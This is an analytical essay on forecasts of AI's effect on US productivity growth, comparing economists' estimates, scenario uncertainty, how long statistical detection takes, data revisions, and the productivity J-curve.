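In Korinek and Suh's (2024) model, growth rises roughly tenfold, to about 18% a year, if AI takes 20 years to learn every task that people do. Cunningham lists this as 18 percentage points of extra growth, but 18% is the total, so the extra is nearer 16 points.

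| Estimate | Country and period | Published figure | Main inputs | Output per hour, pp a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US, ten years | TFP up 0.66% in total | 19.9% exposed, 23% adopted, 27% of labour saved | 0.1 |
| McKinsey, generative AI alone | World, to 2040 | 0.1 to 0.6 pp a year | Mainly the speed of adoption | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | US, ten years | TFP up 0.25 to 0.6 pp a year | 30% saving, adoption by industry | 0.4 to 0.9 |
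| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | US, ten years | TFP up by as much as 0.9 pp a year | 65 industries, wider AI abilities | up to 1.5 |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | Developed countries, ten years | TFP up 0.07 to 1.24 pp a year, central 0.68 | 60% exposed, 50% adopted, 40% of labour saved | 0.1 to 2.1, central 1.1 |
| Aghion and Bunel, past technologies | Europe and US, ten years | 0.8 to 1.3 pp a year | Electricity in the 1920s, computing after 1996 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
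| Goldman Sachs | US, ten years after wide adoption | Just under 1.5 pp a year | Up to a quarter of work automated | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | US, ten years | 1.8 pp a year | Everyone adopts, 80% of task time saved | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | US, ten years | 0.6 to 1.2 pp a year | As above, less failures and bottlenecks | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | US, ten years | Output up 18%, with or without 1 pp a year more | 60% of work, 30% faster | 1.7 to 2.7 |
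| Korinek and Suh | Model economy, 20 years to full automation | Growth of about 18% a year | AI does every task | about 16 |

The OECD team's ranges for US TFP have risen with each paper. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), which came between the two papers in the table, gives 0.3 to 0.7 pp a year. The ranges cover different sets of scenarios, so the rise is only a rough sign that estimates have been moving up.

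These forecasts are not fully independent, because some reuse the assumptions of others. Economists at the International Monetary Fund used Acemoglu's framework and inputs to estimate a gain of about 1% over five years for Europe. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the same 23% adoption share and gets a 1.5% gain by 2035. If the computer-vision study behind that 23% is a poor guide to language models, both estimates and Acemoglu's own are too low for the same reason. At the other end, economists at the Bank for International Settlements assume 1.5 percentage points a year, citing Goldman Sachs and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, and calculate that GDP would be almost 30% higher after a decade. Treating this as further support for a high estimate would count the earlier forecasts twice.

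### Splitting a tenfold gap

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence, so it is easy to see where the two estimates differ. Their central case is TFP growth of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
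| Adoption share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Labour saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour's share of cost | 0.53 | 0.57 | 1.1 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.4 | 100% |

The last column compares the logarithms of the ratios because logarithms turn the multiplied ratios into a sum. Changing the inputs one at a time would make each input's share depend on the order of the changes.

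Nearly half of the gap comes from exposure, which is Aghion and Bunel's weakest figure. They take it from a study that rates the abilities a job needs rather than its tasks, and a job can depend on exposed abilities and still contain a lot of work that AI doesn't speed up. They also acknowledge that the figure measures a share of tasks, not of GDP, and assume the two are similar. Replacing their exposure figure with 47%, the human raters' figure for AI with added software, lowers their central case to 0.54 pp of TFP, or 0.9 pp of output per hour.

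Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on adoption. Acemoglu holds the share of exposed tasks worth automating at 23%, which implies that AI gets no cheaper to use for ten years. Aghion and Bunel use projections from the computer vision study that Acemoglu's figure comes from. In those projections, about half of exposed tasks become worth automating within a decade if costs fall by 22% a year, and about 80% if costs halve each year. Their weak point is that they count a task as soon as automating it would be profitable, but firms usually take longer than that to change how they work.

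The 0.68 pp that Aghion and Bunel call a median is one scenario built from fairly high inputs. The 40% saving is the top of their own range, and 60% exposure is close to the top of a range that starts at 18.5%. Their full range runs from 0.07 to 1.24 pp, and the geometric mean of those endpoints is about 0.3 pp.

They also estimate AI's effect by analogy with earlier technologies. Output per hour in Europe grew by 1.8% a year in 1899–1913 and by 3.1% a year in 1921–32, when factories were adopting electricity, a rise of 1.3 percentage points. The same comparison for computing in the United States gives 0.8 points. This method attributes the whole difference in growth between the two periods to the technology. It also assumes that AI will be about as important as electricity or computing, which is much of what the forecast is supposed to establish.

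### How uncertainty multiplies

Suppose an estimate is the product of three inputs, each of which could be half or twice its central value. If all three were off by a factor of two in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of eight. That is unlikely if the errors are independent, because a high value for one will often offset a low value for another. The errors add in logarithms, and independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Each error is ln 2, or 0.69, so the three combine to 0.69 × √3, or 1.20. Since e^1.20 is about 3.3, the estimate could be about 3.3 times too high or too low, an 11-fold range from bottom to top.

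For example, the scaling-law estimate, after the corrections for bottlenecks and capital, is 0.9 pp a year on output per hour, which gives a range of 0.3 to 3.0. The bottom is 0.6 below the centre and the top is 2.1 above it, because halving a number takes away less than doubling it adds. If the range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the logarithms follow a bell curve, the single most likely value is about 0.5 pp, the median is 0.9 and the average is 1.2. Any of these could be called a "best guess", so a forecaster should say which one they mean. The average is usually the right choice for planning a budget over many possible futures, and it depends heavily on the high outcomes.

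The errors in these inputs are probably correlated, since better models tend to raise exposure, adoption and savings together. But a broad definition of exposure also lowers average savings, because it includes tasks on which AI saves little. The table shows how much these correlations matter for a central estimate of 0.9 pp.

| Correlation between each pair of inputs | Possible error either way | Range, pp a year |
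|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 2.3-fold | 0.4 to 2.1 |
| 0 | 3.3-fold | 0.3 to 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.5-fold | 0.2 to 4.9 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 0.1 to 7.2 |

The upper ends are somewhat too high because shares can't exceed 100%. An adoption share of 60%, for example, could turn out to be 30% but not 120%. Bottlenecks would also hold back the largest gains.

A scenario is a set of assumptions and their result, with no probability attached. Forecasters often build a low case by taking a pessimistic value for every input. If each of three inputs has a one-in-ten chance of being that low or lower, and the inputs are independent and about equally uncertain, the combined result has only about a one-in-75 chance of being as low as the low case. Aghion and Bunel's 0.07 and 1.24 pp come from combining extremes in this way. The same low case would be much more likely if the inputs were strongly correlated, so a forecaster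 who presents a range needs to say how the inputs move together. The middle scenario of three isn't necessarily the most likely, because its position depends on which other two the forecaster chose.

### AI that stays the same and AI that improves

Scenarios are most useful when the inputs change together for a stated reason. The four below take their speed-ups, *s*, from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* and use the bottleneck formula with an elasticity of 0.5, which makes the task entry 2 × (1 − 1/√*s*). In the second scenario, for example, multiplying exposure (19.9%), labour's share (0.57), adoption (60%) and the task entry (0.51) gives a 3.5% gain in TFP. Dividing by 0.6 gives a 5.8% gain in output per hour over ten years, or about 0.6 pp a year.

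| Scenario | Exposure | Adoption share | Speed-up after ten years | Output per hour, pp a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays at its 2025 level and few firms use it | 19.9% | 23% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| AI stays at its 2025 level and most firms use it | 19.9% | 60% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| AI gets faster at the same tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| AI gets faster and takes on more kinds of work | 47% | 80% | 4.2 | 3.2 |

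The second estimate assumes faster AI on the same tasks and is almost double the first. The third also assumes that AI reaches more tasks and more firms, and is nearly three times the second. The fourth scenario is optimistic because it implies a larger and longer productivity boom than the one in the computer years and doesn't account for industries that can't keep up.

The speed-up of 4.2 assumes that models keep cutting task time by 8% a year. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* attributes 56% of that improvement to larger training runs and 44% to better algorithms. The computing power used in training runs grew about sixfold a year, a pace no company can sustain for a decade. If only the algorithms kept improving, the speed-up after ten years would be about 2.6 and the third scenario would give 0.8 pp. The split is uncertain because the study's estimate for computing power alone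 is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Faster research and very fast growth

All these scenarios count only the one-time gain from making existing work cheaper. AI's effect on innovation could last much longer, and Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) regard it as a crucial open question in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*.

In a simple example from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, productivity grows by 2% a year. If the cognitive workers behind that growth become 20% more productive, growth rises to 2.4%, and after ten years output is 4% higher than it would have been. (They give 5%, which is the difference as a share of the economy's starting size.) Their headline projection adds a full percentage point to a baseline of 1.5%, but by the same reasoning, workers who are 30% more productive would add only 0.45 percentage points.

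Even the 0.45 pp figure assumes that all productivity growth comes from cognitive work and rises in full proportion to it. The BLS attributes only about 0.2 pp of annual TFP growth to research and development, and a 30% increase in that would add 0.06 pp. The research channel could add either amount, depending on how much of ordinary growth one attributes to new ideas. The lower figure is probably too low, because managers also raise productivity by copying better methods from competitors, which research budgets don't include.

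Growth of 18% a year needs AI to replace people in production as well. Today, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller returns, because someone has to run them. If machines could do all the work, doubling the machines would double output. Growth would then be

growth = share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out

Suppose an economy invests 20% of its output, needs $3 of capital for each $1 of yearly output and loses 5% of its capital each year. Growth is 20% ÷ 3 − 5%, or 1.7%. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 8.3%, and a second doubling takes it to 21.7%. The higher growth rate lasts as long as investment continues, whereas in an ordinary economy a doubling of productivity raises the level of output and then growth settles back. If the machines also do the research that improves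 them, growth keeps accelerating. In Korinek and Suh's model, the same abundance of machines cuts wages by about 85%, because labour is no longer scarce.

The main counter-argument is that research has weak links too. If a drug project spends half its time on designing molecules and half on clinical trials, AI that designs molecules instantly makes the project only twice as fast. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews several models in which slow steps like these limit growth even when AI takes over much of research. It also describes a 2026 model by Davidson and co-authors in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. So the dispute is about whether AI takes on new tasks faster than the remaining ones come to dominate the time and money that research needs, and there is little evidence on the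 speed of either.

Bazzichi and colleagues model how competition could steer firms toward smaller improvements once AI does enough of the research. AI makes ambitious inventions easier, but it also helps rivals overtake them sooner. They cite a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 in which natural scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. This is weak evidence on growth either way, because AI makes papers easier to write and the scientists who used it may already have been more productive.

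The models that predict very fast growth also rely on a great deal of investment. In GATE, a model built by economists working with Epoch AI, world output grows by 30% a year by 2035, and by 12% even when AI does only 40% of tasks. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, get a one-off gain of 18% from infinite productivity in half of all work. Much of the difference seems to come from investment. GATE assumes a planner who invests whatever is best for the world in the long run, which would have meant putting about $25 trillion into AI in 2025. That year Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $448 billion on capital of all kinds. It seems more likely that the model leaves out some of what holds investors back, such as building times and doubts about whether the AI will work, than that they were passing up enormous returns. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, doesn't expect the US to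 grow by 30% a year over the next decade.

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, use history to bound their scenarios, assuming that AI's effect will resemble that of either computing or an industrial revolution. Income per head grows by 1.8% in 2100 without AI, by 2.1% if AI is like computing and by 4.1% if it is like an industrial revolution. The upper case adds 2.3 percentage points, about a seventh of what Korinek and Suh's model adds. But past revolutions still needed people to do most of the work, so they can't rule out faster growth in an economy that doesn't need people to do most of it.

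### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did attach probabilities to their scenarios. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. They described three levels of ability that AI might reach by 2030, and asked how likely each was and what the economy would look like if it happened. The economists' answers on output per hour were:

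| AI's ability by 2030 | One of the survey's examples | Average probability | Growth 2025–29, % a year | Growth 2045–49, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Does half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Moderate progress | Does almost all such jobs that take five days | 47% | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Rapid progress | Surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks | 14% | 3.2 | 4.0 |
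| No scenario assumed | – | – | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Weighting the three scenarios by their probabilities gives output-per-hour growth of 2.4% a year for 2025–29, but the economists' direct forecast was 2.0%. Although medians and averages don't combine exactly, the same calculation for GDP gives 2.5%, which matches the direct forecast. The gap for output per hour suggests that the headline figure leaves out some of the gain the economists expect. Compared with the slow scenario, the weighted gain from better AI is 0.4 percentage points a year in 2025–29 and about 0.75 in 2045–49. The rapid scenario supplies about 40% of the 2025–29 gain despite its 14% probability, so the economists' beliefs show the lopsidedness described above.

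Cunningham argues that forecasters disagree mainly about how good AI will become, and much less about economics. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that AI researchers expect human-level AI and most economists don't. But when Karger and colleagues tested this on their economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030, disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounted for 16% of the total variation, and disagreement about which level AI would reach accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest was each forecaster's own uncertainty.

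Both views may be right about different people. The survey shows that economists who assume the same AI capabilities still disagree about their effects. But even its rapid scenario describes AI that is better than people at most tasks, while Korinek and Suh assume AI that can do all of them. If weak links matter, automating the last few tasks makes an enormous difference to growth, and the survey can't measure disagreement about that because its scenarios don't go that far.

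### Which assumptions the evidence of late 2026 has overtaken

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates the length of the tasks that AI completes half of the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. That length was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach 27 hours on a newer and harder set of mostly software tasks, and the length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects, against 2.5% for the best agent a year earlier.

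Forecasts that hold AI at its 2023 level are therefore too outdated to serve even as cautious estimates. This applies to Acemoglu's fixed savings, Goldman Sachs's ceiling at difficulty level 4 and the slowest OECD scenario. In software, AI already seems to have passed the "slow" level that economists were asked to imagine for 2030. Dropping that scenario and keeping the relative odds of the other two raises the weighted gain for 2025–29 from 0.4 to about 0.7 pp a year. This adjustment is rough because the scenarios also cover robots and count an ability only when AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

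Acemoglu's assumption that AI would contribute little to science within ten years has also failed, at least in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a year. Proofs are an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check them and no one has to build or test anything.

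Use of AI at work has grown far more slowly than its abilities. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the share of work hours that US workers said AI saved them rose by about a fifth, from 1.8% to 2.2%. One reason is reliability. METR measures the task length at which AI fails half the time, and few firms would hand over work with that failure rate without checking the results. In Anthropic's data from late 2025, The Decoder reports, success fell to 50% at tasks of about 3.5 hours when businesses ran Claude through their own software, but only at about 19 hours in the chat app, where people could correct it. Those corrections helped the AI complete longer tasks, but they also took people's time.

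In the survey, economists also cited past technologies that took decades to bring economic gains, shortages of power and chips, and an ageing population. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, adds that power plants and data centres take many years to build and that businesses take time to integrate new tools. Better models can shorten some of these delays, for instance by writing the software that connects AI to a firm's records, but they do much less to speed up the building of power stations.

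Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts of the share of work hours that AI would assist in 2030. Economists forecast 12.9% under moderate progress and 24.2% under rapid progress, up from an estimated 3.35% in 2024. By the second quarter of 2026 the share was 6.3%. If it keeps rising by about 2 points a year, it will reach roughly 13% at the start of 2030, in line with the moderate forecast. But this measure counts only the hours people spend working with AI. An agent that finishes a two-day project overnight adds to output but adds hardly any hours to the measure, which will therefore increasingly understate how much work AI does as firms delegate whole jobs.

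## How long a small effect takes to show in the statistics

Output per hour includes a project that an agent finishes overnight, because statisticians measure what firms produce. The national figures should therefore eventually show which forecasts were right, but that may take a long time. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (February 2026) estimates that AI raised US productivity growth by about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points over the previous year, and calls even that too generous. An effect that size is small next to the yearly swings in output per hour, which rose by 5.5% in 2020 and fell by 1.6% in 2022 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series.

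### How many years a test needs

The standard deviation measures how far a typical year's growth lies from the average. It is 1.45 pp for the 37 yearly growth rates from 1988 to 2024, and 1.46 pp in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Business Sector* series, which includes farms and runs to 2025. Some of this variation comes from lasting changes in the trend, such as the computer boom. If each year is instead compared with the average of its own period (1988–95, 1996–2004 or 2005 onwards), the standard deviation falls to about 1.1 pp for data ending in 2019 and 1.35 pp for data that include the pandemic. A reasonable middle value is 1.2 pp.

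The number of years needed to detect a rise in growth is then

n = (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The typical error in average growth over n years is the standard deviation of annual growth divided by √n. Researchers usually call a rise statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 times that error, because chance alone produces a gap that large, up or down, 5% of the time. An effect of exactly that size would pass the test half the time. To pass 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the typical error.

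| Extra growth, pp a year | Years needed if the deviation is 0.7 pp | 1.2 pp | 1.45 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 1.0 | 3.8 | 11 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 45 | 66 |
| 0.1 | 380 | 1,100 | 1,600 |

An effect of 1.8 pp, Anthropic's first estimate, would take about 4 years to show, and an effect of 0.5 pp would take about 45 years. The 0.1 pp that CBO has added to its forecast is practically undetectable. The first column uses the deviation of 2011–19, a calm period with no recession, so it applies only if the years ahead are equally calm.

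These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that the old trend is known exactly, that each year's growth is independent of the last, and that the effect arrives all at once. The table below relaxes the first and last assumptions one at a time, using a deviation of 1.2 pp.

| Extra growth, pp a year | Years needed under the simple formula | Old trend estimated from 20 years of data | Effect builds up evenly over ten years |
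|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 11 |
| 1.0 | 11 | 26 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 45 | never | 54 |

"Never" means that 20 years of data leave the old trend so uncertain that no amount of later data can establish a rise of less than about 0.75 pp. A longer baseline helps only if the trend was constant throughout, which it wasn't. Growth in one year is also correlated with growth in the next (about 0.25 in the BLS data), partly because of the shifts in trend. Without adjusting for those shifts, that correlation would lengthen the 11 years to about 19.

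AI's boost might also end before anyone could detect it. If adoption adds 1.0 pp a year for ten years and then stops, the test has a 75% chance of detecting the effect by the end of the decade. If it adds 0.5 pp, the chance is 26%. In the 0.5 pp case, a measured rise would be significant only if it were at least 0.74 pp, which would require chance to inflate the true effect by about half or more. Early significant estimates of small effects therefore tend to be too large.

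### Revisions, recessions and overlapping figures

Quarterly figures arrive sooner than annual ones, but they are noisier and are revised after publication. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the first estimate for that quarter as an annual rate, the growth that a full year at the same pace would bring. Analysts at the Bureau of Labor Statistics find that the third estimate differs from the first by between −1.0 and +1.4 percentage points about 80% of the time, so the 3.6% could easily become 2.6% or 5.0%. The Bureau first put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, then lowered it to 1.8% in its next release, reprinted in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

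Revisions continue for years, mostly because better data on output come in or the government changes how it measures output. Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*, compared the first estimates for 2000–2015 with those published five years later. The typical quarterly growth rate had moved up or down by 1.64 pp. Many of these changes cancel out in a long average, but average growth over the period still ended up 0.32 pp lower than first reported, a revision three times the size of AI's effect in CBO's forecast.

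Recessions also distort the figures. In 2009 output per hour rose by 4.4% because firms cut hours faster than output fell, not because they had discovered better methods. Economists can correct TFP for how hard firms are working their existing staff and equipment, which gives utilisation-adjusted TFP. The correction is itself an estimate, and Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, note that it may also change with hindsight.

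Growth over the past year is steadier than the quarterly rate, but consecutive readings share data. It was 2.1% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The year ending in September shares three of its four quarters with the year ending in June, so eight consecutive readings contain less than three years of growth. Treating them as eight separate observations underestimates the error of their average by almost half. Over a long run of readings treated this way, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time raises one about a third of the time. One bad quarter also lowers four consecutive readings, and growth then appears to jump when that quarter drops out of the comparison.

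### Two changes of trend that economists saw late

US productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s and accelerated in the mid-1990s. Both shifts were larger than most forecasts of AI's effect. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects what official and private forecasters believed about the trend at the time.

The trend fell from about 3% a year in the mid-1960s to about 1.5% in the 1970s. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, still put it at 2.8% in 1971. It moved to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% only in 1979. In the 1990s, forecasters were slow to recognise a rise:

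| Early in | CBO's estimate of the trend, % | Council's estimate, % | Previous year's growth as now measured, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

The last column is from today's BLS data, which those forecasters did not have. The figures they saw changed a good deal in the late 1990s, partly because in 1999 the BEA began to count software that firms write for themselves as output.

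Average productivity growth rose by about 1.6 pp between 1988–95 and 1996–2004, and the formula gives four to five years to detect a shift of that size. Forecasters took about that long, as their estimates jumped at the start of 2000, four years after the acceleration began. Growth fell back to about 1.5% a year from 2005, about five years after the estimates jumped and two years after the economist Robert Gordon raised his estimate of the trend to 2.5%.

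Edge and colleagues show that a very simple rule reproduces these forecasts well:

new trend estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

Suppose AI raised the trend by 1 pp tomorrow and growth then ran exactly at the new rate. By this rule, forecasters would have recognised 0.46 pp of the rise after five years and 0.71 pp after ten. The 0.115 is uncertain. With the higher alternative of 0.22, forecasters would recognise half the rise in under three years instead of nearly six, but they would also react more to noise.

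Estimates of trend growth for a given year can keep changing for decades. Goto and colleagues find that most revisions come from adding later years' growth data rather than from corrections to the original data. CBO, for example, first estimated underlying TFP growth at 1.3% for 1999 and 1.2% for 2010. After a revision in 2021, its estimates for those years were about 2.6% and 3.0%.

Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella, in *Following the Trend*, report that a model combining many economic indicators detects shifts in long-run growth promptly, even with the data available at the time. Extra indicators help to separate a recession from a change of trend, so they should shorten the wait, but probably not by enough to reveal an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point quickly.

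### Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The blog IP Carrier (2026) calls AI the most significant current case of this paradox.

Economists have several explanations for the original productivity paradox. One is that computers were still a small part of the economy. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) reports that computers reached about 5% of the value of business equipment in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit, and had been half that ten years earlier. Another explanation is that firms had to reorganise before computers paid off. The Economist points out that much of the 1990s productivity revival came from retailers, who used computers to transform their logistics and stock control. Sceptics such as Gordon argue that digital technology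 matters less than electricity or running water did. The statistics may also have missed gains that did occur.

Too few years of data may also explain why Solow didn't see computers in the productivity statistics. Oliner and Sichel later estimated that computing contributed 0.68 pp a year to growth in output per hour in 1974–90. At a standard deviation of 1.2 pp, an effect that size takes about 24 years to detect even with a known trend, and Solow had about 13. Other sources of growth were also weakening at the time. He could therefore have been right about the statistics even if computers were already helping substantially.

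### Prices that miss better quality

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so when they miss a quality improvement, they either count it as inflation or leave it out. If consumer services that make up a tenth of the economy improve by 3% a year at unchanged prices and statisticians don't adjust for it, measured growth is 0.3 percentage points a year too low.

Bontadini and colleagues conclude that no existing official price index captures the full fall in the cost of AI. They propose an index that would track the cost of a unit of useful AI output, whether the saving comes from the chips or the models. *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that new firms tend to undercut established ones and that official price indexes also miss this, which makes real output look smaller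 than it is.

Unmeasured quality improvements can't by themselves explain a slowdown in measured productivity growth, because statisticians have always missed some of them. As Syverson says, the mismeasurement has to have grown around the time growth slowed. If price indexes understated quality improvements by 0.3 pp a year in 2015 and still do, measured growth is too low in both years, but the change between them is correct. Someone who believes that AI's gains are hidden in this way has to argue that statisticians now miss more than they used to.

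### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) sets out the most developed theory of hidden gains. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to redesign its processes, retrain people and try out new products. This work is an investment, because it pays off for years, but the national accounts mostly treat it as a running cost. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high later, when they benefit from the uncounted assets. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, roughly in a J shape.

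Suppose people in an economy work 100 hours a year and make one unit of goods an hour. Over four years they divert a total of 12 hours to reorganising work around AI, and each of those hours adds 0.2 units to output in every later year.

| Year | Hours making goods | Hours reorganising | Measured output | Measured growth per hour | Growth if the reorganisation counted as output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
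| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 98 | 2 | 98.0 | −2.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 96 | 4 | 96.4 | −1.6% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 96 | 4 | 97.2 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 98 | 2 | 100.0 | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 102.4 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 102.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the strong growth in years 4 and 5 comes from people going back to their ordinary work. A forecaster using only the measured figures would be too pessimistic in year 2 and far too optimistic in year 5. The official accounts would also record the final 2.4% as TFP growth, although the economy invested 12 hours of work to get it, just as it would have invested in a machine.

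Syverson gives a formula for the general case, on the assumption that the hidden capital grows as fast as ordinary capital:

true TFP growth = (1 − *h*) × measured TFP growth + *h* × (growth of hidden investment − growth of capital)

Here *h* is hidden investment as a share of all output, including the hidden part. If *h* is 2%, measured TFP growth is 0.9%, hidden investment grows by 30% a year and capital by 3%, then true TFP growth is 1.4%, about 0.5 percentage points above the measured rate. If growth in hidden investment slows to 3% a year, the error almost vanishes, even though firms are investing more than before. The error depends on how fast hidden investment grows relative to the capital stock. Research and development therefore causes little mismeasurement, because the rate of R&D investment has been stable for decades, even though each dollar of it seems to come with another dollar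 of hidden capital.

Because nobody records the hidden investment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If investors value a firm at much more than its recorded assets, the difference may be the value of its know-how. An earlier study found that each dollar of computer hardware and software was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4, and they mainly use $10. On this basis, true TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, which implies that official statistics understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between the two dates.

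Even so, the correction doesn't explain why productivity growth fell after 2004. Syverson reports that it makes the slowdown slightly larger, at least up to 2018. The estimates also assume that share prices reflect know-how. If investors are paying for a firm's monopoly power, or are too optimistic, the method counts the extra share value as hidden capital. This is a particular worry for AI, where valuations depend heavily on hopes about the future.

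The 2018 paper found small but growing effects for AI itself. Four years later, Syverson used the example of Australia, where firms were investing about $1.9 billion a year in AI. If each dollar came with $5 of hidden investment, GDP would be 0.4% higher than recorded. With AI investment growing by 24% a year, counting the hidden part would add only about 0.1 pp to growth. AI investment is much larger now, but a good deal of it goes into data centres, which a cloud company can build without its customers reorganising anything.

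Bounfour and colleagues estimated the same kind of correction for listed firms in five countries between 2006 and 2020. In the United States, official figures understated TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year because of software, and by up to 1.6 points when research and organisational capital were included. The gaps in France, Germany, Britain and Japan were much smaller. The researchers suggest this is because firms there use American software and have avoided expensive reorganisation. Where a country's data implied no hidden investment, they substituted the five-country average, which biases the method towards finding hidden investment.

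The usual objection to the J-curve is that it can explain any productivity figure, because weak growth can be attributed to firms investing and strong growth to firms reaping the benefits. In early 2026, for example, Fortune (2026) reported that Brynjolfsson put US productivity growth in 2025 at roughly 2.7% and saw the country moving into a "harvest phase". Imas, reviewing the evidence at about the same time, thought the economy might still be on the descending part of the curve. The official figure for 2025 was later put at 2.1%, which is close to the long-run average and consistent with either view.

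The theory is more testable than this suggests, because the formula limits how much growth hidden investment can conceal. If hidden investment grows by 30% a year and the other figures are as above, it must equal nearly 4% of output to conceal one percentage point of TFP growth. That is over $1 trillion a year in a $30 trillion economy. If hidden investment doubled every year, about 1% of output would be enough. Either amount should show up in training budgets, consultancy bills and how staff spend their time. The theory also implies that a harvest starts only after hidden investment begins to grow more slowly than capital. If the harvest has begun, there should be evidence that firms are slowing their reorganisation, but spending on AI was still rising fast in 2026.

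Some direct evidence of early losses comes from research by McElheran, Yang, Kroff and Brynjolfsson, quoted by IP Carrier. They found that industrial firms using AI had more unfinished goods in stock and lower productivity and profits at first, with gains coming later. Part of this loss may be real, since a factory that sets up a new system badly produces less. People use the name J-curve both for real losses and for output that statisticians fail to count.

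### Tests on industries, firms and occupations

Researchers can detect an effect sooner by comparing parts of the economy that use AI heavily with parts that don't. Recessions and revisions affect both groups, which cancels much of the noise, and the comparison provides many more observations. Suppose there are 60 industries of equal size, each with a standard deviation of 4 pp in yearly growth, and AI adds 1 pp a year to growth in half of them. The effect on the whole economy is 0.5 pp, which takes 45 years to detect in the national total. A comparison of the two halves would detect AI's effect in about 8 years if the industries' fluctuations are otherwise unrelated. Detailed data arrive late, though, and CSIS notes that the latest published figures by industry cover 2024.

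Comparisons of firms or workers can have even more statistical power. Random trials also ensure that the two groups were alike to begin with, whereas firms that choose to adopt AI early may have been growing faster anyway. Studies of occupations are limited because official statistics record hours and pay by occupation but not output. They can show AI changing who works and for how much, but not whether anyone has become more productive.

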